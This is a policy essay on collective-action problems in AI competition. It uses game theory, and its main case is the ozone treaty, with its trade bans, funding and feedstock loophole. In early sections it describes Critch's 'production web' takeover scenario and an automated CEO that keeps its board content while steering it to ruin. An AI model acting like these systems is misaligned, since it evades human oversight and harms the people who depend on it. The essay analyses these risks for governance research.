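# Lessons from ozone, climate, fisheries, finance and antitrust for AI risks that no one directs

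## What a harmful process without a villain is

An agentless process is a harmful process that continues because of many actors' incentives, regardless of who fills each role. Overfishing is an example. If a skipper leaves fish for next year, other boats will catch them, so every skipper has reason to take them now, and the stock shrinks although nobody wants it to. When one skipper retires, another catches the fish. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each actor does best by not contributing to a common good, though all would be better off if all contributed.

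Some researchers fear that competition to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) is a harmful process without a villain. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, may release a model sooner than its own staff think wise because a rival is about to release one. A government may decline to regulate its developers for fear that other governments will not regulate theirs. If these researchers are right, correcting one company changes little, and a remedy has to change the situation all developers face. Governments have tried such remedies for the ozone layer, the climate, fish stocks, financial markets, and markets where prices stay high without a conspiracy, with widely differing results.

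### Robust agent-agnostic processes

In AI research, the term for this idea is robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. Andrew Critch coined it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) for processes among many actors that tend to play out the same way whoever carries out which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front, who choose the route, may change places with those following them several times without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk that one person out of it.

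A process that survives disturbance probably contains something that corrects departures from its course, which Critch calls a control loop. A thermostat is a simple example. Competitive pressure has a similar effect in a market. Firms that produce faster and more cheaply win customers and capital, and firms that fall behind copy them or close, so production speeds up no matter which firms lead. Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent with its own aims. He counts some of these processes as beneficial, including the routines of "high-reliability organizations", which operate dangerous technology with very few accidents.

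Critch's main story of a harmful process without a villain is the "production web". Competing companies sell AI software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Firms that do not adopt it fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and they sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them. By the time people recognise that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need and machines do not. Critch also tells versions that differ in the details but end the same way. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep pace and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract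 the business, and stricter countries give way or fall behind.

Critch offers no data for these stories. One reader commented under the post that the stories assume the most efficient change always wins, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can revolt. Still, the variants suggest that if competitive pressure is as strong as Critch supposes, blocking one route leaves the others open.

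Critch derives two kinds of intervention. On the agent-focused view, the natural step is to ensure that every agent has a strong preference against humans being marginalised or going extinct. On the agent-agnostic view, it is to reduce the pressure to produce to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative and less competitive ways of interacting. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but concedes that researchers still have to work out what level of pressure is tolerable.

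### Structural risk and feedback loops

Two years earlier, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had reached a similar view in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. With an avalanche, they note, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that arise from the incentives and relations among actors. These risks often stay about the same after any one actor changes behaviour.

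One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, so better sensors would not have helped. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

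*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that structure is a way of looking at risks, not a separate list of them. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but also involved some incompetence, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. The paper treats Critch's concept as essentially the same idea as structural risk, but Critch writes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the control loops that make such processes persist.

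Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into those that begin with social conditions, those that begin with an AI system, and harmful feedback loops between the two. In his account of the AI race, companies rush deployment to stay ahead of competitors, states fund AI for national security, and the public money speeds up the commercial race further. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are part of the same loop. They grew out of mistrust and, according to Kilian, set off a black market in chips and sped up China's own chip-making.

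Kilian's loops are reinforcing, like a race that gains speed with each turn, while Critch's are correcting, like a thermostat that returns a room to its earlier temperature. This difference matters for remedies. A short interruption can sometimes break a reinforcing loop because it gives the participants time to stop reacting to one another. In a correcting loop, the old course is likely to resume as soon as the interruption ends.

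### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, describes more exactly why nobody stops. In the first two tables below, two firms choose between holding back and pressing on. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, pressing on is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B presses on |
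|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A and B must each choose whether to press on or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing on and 3 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by pressing on, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both press on and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking it. A penalty of 2 for pressing on would make holding back the better choice in both cases.

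In a stag hunt, holding back is a player's best choice if the other player also holds back. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A presses on** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above two in three. That confidence is enough without a penalty. With many players, there may be a threshold number of participants at which it becomes worthwhile for the rest to join.

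Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Suppose there are ten countries, and any country that restrains itself loses 5 but brings all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1 each.

| Free-riding: other countries holding back | Payoff to a country that holds back | Payoff to a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

Each country is always better off by 4 if it leaves the effort to the others. Yet each gets 5 if all ten make the effort and nothing if none does. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, which is harder to police than one with two because a single defector hardly changes the total.

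It is still unclear which game fits AI, but the players' own statements are some evidence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage. Someone with those preferences is in a stag hunt. A company that would race ahead even if all its rivals stopped is in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not change its conduct.

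### Five older cases and their loops

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. A producer that stopped selling CFCs lost its customers to other producers, while the ozone loss harmed everyone. Low prices led more manufacturers to design products around the gases, and sales grew.

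Whoever burns coal, oil or gas gets all of the energy and bears a tiny part of the warming. Cheap fuel encourages people to build power stations, vehicles and suburbs that need it. These last for decades and keep demand for fuel high, and the fuel sales pay for more extraction.

In a fishery open to all, each boat catches less per day as the stock shrinks. Owners respond by buying larger boats and better gear, often on credit, and then need larger catches to repay the loans.

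Investors often buy assets with borrowed money and pledge those assets as security. When prices fall, lenders demand repayment and borrowers have to sell. Even if each borrower is acting prudently, the sales lower prices further, which forces the next group of borrowers to sell.

Where a few firms sell much the same product, each can watch the others' prices. Each expects its rivals to match a price cut within days, so a cut would win few customers and reduce the margin on every sale. No firm cuts, and prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. The expected response discourages any firm from moving away from the high price, so the feedback loop is a correcting one. The case also differs from the other four in who suffers, because the firms escape their own prisoner's dilemma through cooperation that harms their customers.

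### How far each case lacked a villain

Each of the five cases had some culprits. A few chemical companies, the largest of them DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs. Carbon emissions look much less diffuse when attributed to fuel producers rather than to the people who drive cars and heat houses. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 32 companies accounted for more than half of fossil carbon emissions in 2024, down from 36 the year before. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors* (2025), an update to the database behind these figures, found that states owned 16 of the 20 largest emitters in 2023.

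Some of these producers also help make the rules they operate under. Gilliver (2026) reports the charge that they are "actively sabotaging" climate action, and that many of the most polluting state-owned firms went on to block a fossil fuel phase-out roadmap at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. Plaintiffs now use the database as evidence in court (Carbon Majors, 2026).

The database counts carbon by producer, so it assigns to an oil company the carbon that its customers burn. It shows which companies could cut production, but not what would happen if one did. Other producers might well sell more. An industry can have very few members and still be agentless in Critch's sense, because any one of them is replaceable. Concentration changes the number of parties that a remedy has to bind. Agentlessness is a matter of degree. Fisheries with thousands of boats are near one end of the scale,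 and tacit collusion is near the other, since it requires a small number of firms that understand the situation perfectly well.

AI experts appear to think that someone can be responsible for addressing a risk even when it comes from a competitive race. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts' average estimate was a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, within five years if nobody took new precautions. They held developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies most responsible for addressing AI risks. Assuming pragmatic precautions were in place, they still gave five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%, but competitive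 dynamics was not among them. These numbers are beliefs, not observed frequencies, but they suggest that the panel thought the race could be influenced.

Talk of structure can excuse people who deserve blame. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), for example, argues that organisations building AI may drift toward failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational dynamics. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) considers most of the existential risk from AI structural, as with climate change, but still expects negligent and reckless deployment. He objects to the word "accident" because it absolves developers who should have known better. People readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, a commenter replied, whereas Krueger's preferred term, "structural", sounds as if no particular person or organisation was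 in the wrong.

A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the finer distinctions that lawyers draw: intent, a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance of harm, negligence about a chance the actor should have known of, and accident. The decision to switch off Uber's emergency brake looks more like recklessness or negligence than accident. Competitive pressure helps to explain why the engineers made that decision, but it does not put it in a less serious category.

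### Whether obedient AI would end the problem

Several researchers who commented on Critch's post doubted that a production web could form if each AI system were aligned with its owners, meaning that it did what they wanted. A company's system would then warn the board of the coming disaster, and the systems advising governments would warn heads of state. The leading powers already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, the scenario depends on individual systems being misaligned, and technical work on alignment would remove most of the danger. A firm that spent a few percent of its income on what its owners value would also lose ground to its rivals only very slowly.

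Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, a board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the system to proceed without them. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Each company moves further from what its board wanted, even though its system follows instructions. Critch put the chance that such a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

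His critics answered that a system which keeps its board content while leading it to ruin is a central example of misalignment. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "misalignment" means. The rest is about whether a few powerful actors who can see a shared danger will agree in time to limit it. Good advice from machines would help in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is doubt about whether the others will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players already know the payoffs and would need help making binding commitments. One commenter compared the hopeful outcome to the avoidance of nuclear war and the gloomy one to the slow response to climate change, so the disagreement is also partly about history.

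### What five cases can prove

Writers on AI governance often draw analogies to older technologies, especially nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the nuclear comparison. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect and that private companies lead its development. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close resemblance, because it can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people take seriously, and give warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Although chips are very different from uranium, that failure is a reason to expect trouble for any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

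Hatz also lists the weaknesses of such arguments: we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise, the nuclear age is a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. Five cases are better than one, but they are not a random sample. The ozone treaty is famous largely because it worked, and remedies that negotiators dropped early leave few traces. The cases also differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. A single success shows that a mechanism can work, and a failure can reveal a condition it needs, but we cannot infer from either how likely the mechanism is to work for AI.

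A remedy works if it reduces the harmful quantity below what it would otherwise have been. The number of countries that signed a treaty does not show this, and neither does a fall alone. Emissions drop in a recession without any climate policy, and a catch can shrink because the fish are gone. Estimating a remedy's effect requires a comparison, such as firms or regions it did not cover, the trend before it began, or a model of the industry without it.

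Researchers have yet to agree on what quantity to measure for AI. Producers sell CFCs by the tonne, and each tonne of a given gas does roughly the same damage wherever it escapes. Compute, the amount of computation used to train or run AI models, can also be measured, but the same amount can support a cancer study or a cyberattack.

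## How the ozone treaty made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that limits CFCs, is the usual example of governments solving a collective-action problem. No authority could force a country to sign it or stop a signatory from leaving. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that under these conditions a treaty works only if countries find it attractive to sign and then to do what they promised. Such a treaty is called self-enforcing.

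### Why voluntary treaties stay small

An example with invented numbers shows how hard this is. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. A country that cuts its pollution pays 3.5, and the cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all 100 cut their pollution, each gains a net 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

Now suppose some of them sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the signatories as a group. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from cutting, so they do nothing. Four members would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they cut. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would then stop cutting and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. No fifth country wants to join either, because it gets 4 without cutting if it stays out and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 if it joined.

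The treaty therefore stops at four members. Together the 100 countries gain 386, or 4% of the 9,650 they would gain from full cooperation, and each outsider gains eight times as much as each member. The number of members depends only on the cost and benefit of a cut, so the treaty would still have four members in a world of 1,000 such countries.

### Adding a trade ban

Suppose the members also refuse to trade with non-members, and each lost trading partner costs a country 0.1. A country is deciding whether to join when k of the other 99 have joined and will keep cutting whatever it decides. If it joins, its own cut brings it 1 and costs it 3.5, and it loses trade with the 99 − k countries still outside. If it stays out, it loses trade with the k members. Its gain from joining is therefore 1 − 3.5 + 0.1(2k − 99).

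| Other countries already in | Gain from joining without a trade ban | Gain from joining with a trade ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −12.4 |
| 30 | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| 62 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 80 | −2.5 | 3.6 |
| 99 | −2.5 | 7.4 |

Without the ban, a country does better by staying out of the treaty however many others have joined, but the ban makes joining the better choice once more than 62 others are in. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a tipping point. Once every country has joined, the penalty that holds the treaty together applies to no one, so members lose nothing by keeping it.

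Below the tipping point, however, the ban hurts the countries that join. The first four members would each lose 96 trading partners, at a cost of 9.6. Negotiators can avoid this with a minimum-participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until a stated number of countries have ratified it. If that number is 64, early signatories risk nothing. When the treaty takes effect, each member has 63 fellow members and prefers to stay, and each outsider prefers to join.

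A clause that cancelled the treaty if any of the 100 countries refused to join would not make the trade ban unnecessary. If one country refused, the other 99 could still get 95.5 each by going ahead without it, and the holdout would expect them to do so. The threat of a trade ban is more credible because a ban against a single holdout lowers each member's payoff by 0.1 and the holdout's by 9.9.

Whether a country gains by joining also depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.02 per lost partner, no country would gain by joining, even if it were the last one outside. At 0.5 per partner, the tipping point would fall to 52.

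### The parts of the Protocol

The Protocol at first required members to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. This condition worked better than a head count would have, because countries differ so much in size. American industry alone used a third of all CFCs, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), so the treaty could hardly have started without the United States. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

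Under the trade ban, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them by January 1993. They also agreed to stop importing listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. A non-member was exempt if it could show that it was fully complying with the treaty. The ban also limited leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places without the restriction, because a company that moved its CFC plant to a non-member would have lost its customers in member countries.

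An accounting rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join the Protocol. The Protocol counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member, its counted consumption was 80 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one.

Members can speed up the deadlines for chemicals already on the list without new ratifications. Adding chemicals requires an amendment. A member that has not ratified the amendment counts as a non-member for trade in the chemicals the amendment covers, so each amendment renews the incentive to join.

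A penalty large enough to make most countries join may not be enough for one with unusually high costs. Suppose that one of the 100 countries in the example has to pay 12 for its cut. Even if all the others had joined, joining would leave it worse off by 1.1 (1 − 12 + 9.9). But its joining would benefit each of the other 99 countries by 1.1, with 1 coming from the cut and 0.1 from restored trade. Their combined gain would be 99 times its loss, so they could compensate it for joining and still be better off.

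The members agreed on such compensation in London in 1990. Their Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. Richer members contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, which makes it harder for any of them to leave the cost to others. Developed and developing countries hold seven seats each on the Fund's executive committee, and a vote passes only with two thirds of each group. Money moved slowly in the early years. By 1997 the World Bank had projects worth $250 million, meant to eliminate over 50,000 of the roughly 200,000 tonnes still in use in developing countries, at about $5 a kilogram. In November 2026 the members agreed on a Fund budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the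 treaty's administrative office.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person also received ten extra years to comply. Developed countries eventually agreed to phase out CFCs by the end of 1995, and developing countries had until 2010. Since these countries used so little, the delay did limited damage to the ozone layer. But it also created a problem for them. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were tying them to technology that would soon be obsolete.

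Other provisions lowered the cost of compliance. Each limit covered a group of similar chemicals, weighted by how much each harms the ozone layer, so a country could start with those that were easiest to replace. Members could also exempt essential uses, such as certain medical products, laboratory work and solid rocket motors, and they reviewed these exemptions periodically. They based their decisions on reports from expert panels about the state of the ozone layer and which substitutes were ready.

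The panels sometimes advised against a measure. The treaty's original text raised the possibility of banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, from electronics to frozen food. In 1993 the technology panel reported that detecting traces of the gases in such goods was either very expensive or impossible, and the members dropped the idea.

### India's decision to join

India had reason to free-ride because it was planning to make and use more CFCs, and at first it refused to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on interviews with Barrett, reports that India joined in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and the members had offered to help pay for the phase-out. According to the OECD, the members set aside $160 million for the Fund's first three years and another $80 million for the accession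 of India and China.

This is what Barrett's theory predicts, but the ban and the money came too close together to tell which mattered more. The import ban had been in force for about two years before India joined, so it was probably not enough without the Fund. But the ban on exports to non-members was about to begin, and India may have joined to avoid it. The OECD considers it far from straightforward to separate the effects of the trade measures from those of the rest of the treaty.

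### Penalties or joint problem-solving

In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor give more of the credit to joint problem-solving. They call the ozone treaty an example of "experimentalist" governance. Governments set a broad goal without knowing exactly how to reach it. Committees of engineers and officials then look for solutions for one use of the chemicals at a time, and governments revise the targets as they learn what is possible. On this view, threats matter mainly because they make it risky for companies to do nothing, which gives them a reason to share what they know.

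The history of the targets supports Sabel and Victor. In 1987 the members promised to halve CFC use by 1998. Five years later they promised to end almost all of it by the end of 1995. Expert panels reported faster progress than expected, which explains this change better than a trade ban does. A ban can make countries accept a given target, but it does not explain why the members kept choosing stricter ones.

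But governments had tried cooperation without penalties before. From 1977 they ran a joint plan of research on the ozone layer, and in 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share information. Neither produced an international limit on CFCs. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence of danger was weaker then; British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica only after governments had agreed on the convention. Still, expert committees give a country no reason to join if it can benefit from the ozone layer without joining. Penalties and payments probably explain why so many countries joined, while joint problem-solving probably explains why the cuts were so deep. Another explanation, that DuPont and other producers expected to profit from substitutes, concerns the cost of making the cuts.

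### Whether the treaty changed behaviour

Some economists doubt that the treaty had any effect. They argue that countries signing a voluntary agreement will commit only to what they would have done anyway. There is some evidence for this view. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, all before the Protocol existed.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tested the argument by estimating what countries would have done without a treaty. They used data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the Protocol took effect, to estimate how CFC production varied with income per person. They projected that relationship forward and concluded that production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the Protocol.

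They also found that production rose with income up to about $16,000 per person, in 1986 dollars, and fell beyond that. So the sceptics may be partly right about rich countries, some of which might have reduced production without a treaty. Most of the growth that the treaty prevented would have come from poorer countries as they developed, so its effect probably depended heavily on recruiting countries such as India and China.

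The projection assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they did before 1988. The ozone hole became known only in 1985, so the data include little of the response to it, and some countries would surely have cut back once they understood the danger. Tripling is therefore better read as a high estimate. Swanson and Mason also compared their projection with the members' promises, which does not show whether the members kept them.

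The later record suggests that most of them did. The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs remain in it for decades. Levels of these substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization also publishes a scientific assessment with the UN Environment Programme every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept their policies in place. The next edition, listed as NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of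 the year.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the treaty's effect. In its September bulletin, WMO (2026) described the 2025 hole as one of the smallest in recent decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes the greater loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

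### The feedstock exemption

The recovery would probably be faster if the members had not exempted feedstock, the raw material that factories use to make other chemicals. Manufacturers are supposed to transform a feedstock completely, so the Protocol does not count it as production. The exemption looked harmless in the early 1990s because experts estimated that well-run plants let about 0.5% of the material escape. They also expected use to fall, because a major feedstock, carbon tetrachloride, was used mostly to make CFCs, which were about to be phased out.

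Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that both expectations were wrong. The use of controlled chemicals as feedstock rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and air measurements showed that far more was escaping than the experts had assumed. Typical losses are now estimated at 3.6% of production, with 2.5% lost while the feedstock is being made, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% when it is converted into something else. The estimate for carbon tetrachloride is 4.3%.

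Environmental policy caused part of the growth. The first substitutes for CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Governments are now restricting hydrofluorocarbons too, and manufacturers make some of the replacements from carbon tetrachloride. Another feedstock goes into a plastic used in electric car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues projected that if losses continue at their present rates, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073. If losses had dropped to 0.5% in 2024, the return would come in 2066. The delay is about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. The projection assumes that the use of most feedstocks stops growing after 2034. If the use of all feedstocks kept growing until 2050 as it did in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years.

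The official forecast for this return had already slipped from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to emissions from feedstocks and leaking old equipment, and partly to revised models.

Feedstock users are breaking no rule, unlike the factories that secretly made CFC-11 in the 2010s. The treaty's members have to approve each essential use and review it later, but feedstock use has no ceiling, so it could grow as fast as demand.

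### Certifying countries for AI

The nearest AI counterpart to the Protocol's trade ban is a proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, for enforcing agreed safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. A country might have to apply both bans to keep its own certificate. That condition would help because, under any trade ban, each member is tempted to keep trading with outsiders while the others bear the losses from the boycott.

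The standards would apply to the models that take the most computation to train. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Trager's group suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The import ban resembles the measure that the ozone treaty's members gave up in 1993. A car designed with the help of AI shows no trace of it, just as a circuit board shows no trace of the CFCs used to clean it. Customs officers could stop AI services sold from an uncertified country, but would have trouble identifying most goods made with AI's help. Members could instead ban whole categories of imports, but that would be a much larger penalty and would cost members more to impose.

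Withholding chips is a more practical penalty. Scholefield and colleagues note that the supply chain for computing hardware is concentrated, which makes compute possible to detect, measure and withhold. But a country that loses access to foreign chips has a reason to make its own, and the penalty weakens as it succeeds. Kilian believes that American export limits have already had this effect on China. Unlike the Protocol's ban, those limits also would not end if China joined a safety agreement, so they give it no reason to join one.

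Barrett's tipping point would probably matter most for countries that neither make advanced chips nor train leading models. They would lose little by accepting certification but could lose a great deal if excluded. The United States and China are harder cases, because each is powerful enough to resist exclusion and a treaty that lacked either one would miss much of the problem. The treaty could therefore enter into force only once countries with a set share of the world's compute had joined, much as the Protocol required a share of CFC consumption.

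An AI equivalent of the Multilateral Fund is harder to design. The Fund could pay the incremental cost of giving up CFCs because engineers could calculate it. An AI fund could pay for regulators, auditors and secure data centres in poorer countries, or give certified countries access to advanced models or computing time. Neither would do much for a leading country asked to slow down, which would lose growth and military advantage. The ozone money went from heavy users of CFCs to light ones, whereas in AI the countries with the most to give up are already the richest in the field.

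The feedstock exemption also has a likely parallel in AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only a model's initial training or also later training and the computation used to run it. A treaty that counted only initial training would exempt the rest without limit, and developers would have a strong reason to move their effort there.

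### Leaving an AI treaty

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty that caps training compute should end. It reviews the exit terms of eight cases, including nuclear arms treaties, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None sets conditions under which the whole agreement lapses because it has achieved its purpose. Most focus on how a single country may withdraw.

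Finke assumes a five-year AI treaty between China and the members of NATO. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea of settling the details later from the Vienna Convention, but his treaty would impose limits from the start because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

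A member could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke is thinking of a non-member country acquiring enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest a leading data centre has been built is about that long, so members would have time to respond. If there were no such country, he would leave the clause out. Withdrawal clauses have caused trouble before. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still reject North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

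In Barrett's example, a right to leave does little harm because a country that left when all the others stayed would lose 7.4. The Paris agreement has no such penalty, and the United States has twice used its withdrawal clause. Finke assumes that members would stay in an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, which makes his treaty more like Paris than Montreal. If only reputation kept members in, four months' notice of withdrawal would also protect them unequally. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China withdrew, the United States would have some time to react before losing its lead, but if the United States withdrew, China would start from behind.

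## Whether a cheap substitute has to come first

The history of CFCs only partly supports the view that a cheap substitute has to come first. A common explanation for the ozone treaty's success is that industry already had substitutes to sell. Jehn, for example, writes that the big CFC producers backed a phase-out only once they had them, and Sunstein (2011) gives much of the credit to American companies whose research led to the replacements. If a cheap substitute does have to come first, treaties and penalties can do little until engineers have made the harmful activity unnecessary.

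### From spray cans to refrigerators

Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone. Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs, and they were easy to change because a pump or another propellant would work. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other companies followed, and the United States banned CFC propellants in 1978.

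CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It found several candidates, but manufacturers expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, according to Edward Parson's 2003 history of the treaty, as summarised by Dugoua (2023) in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. Parson's essay *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two expert studies from 1979. One concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the other put the limit at 50%.

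In the early 1980s, new scientific reports lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes around 1981.

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 reopened the question. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company endorsed an international limit. It said that alternatives could be sold in volume in about five years if companies had the necessary incentives, which neither customers nor regulators had provided.

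Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987. Three American senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, and in March its chairman refused. An international panel then reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont promised to stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Company officials still thought alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont therefore committed to stop making CFCs before it had a replacement for one of their main uses.

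### Why DuPont changed its position

Substitutes made it possible to regulate CFCs in spray cans. The same is partly true of the treaty's first target, because companies could make large early cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less. But replacements for the remaining uses were not ready in 1987, according to DeSombre (2000) in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. DuPont resumed its research into substitutes only in 1986, when negotiations were under way.

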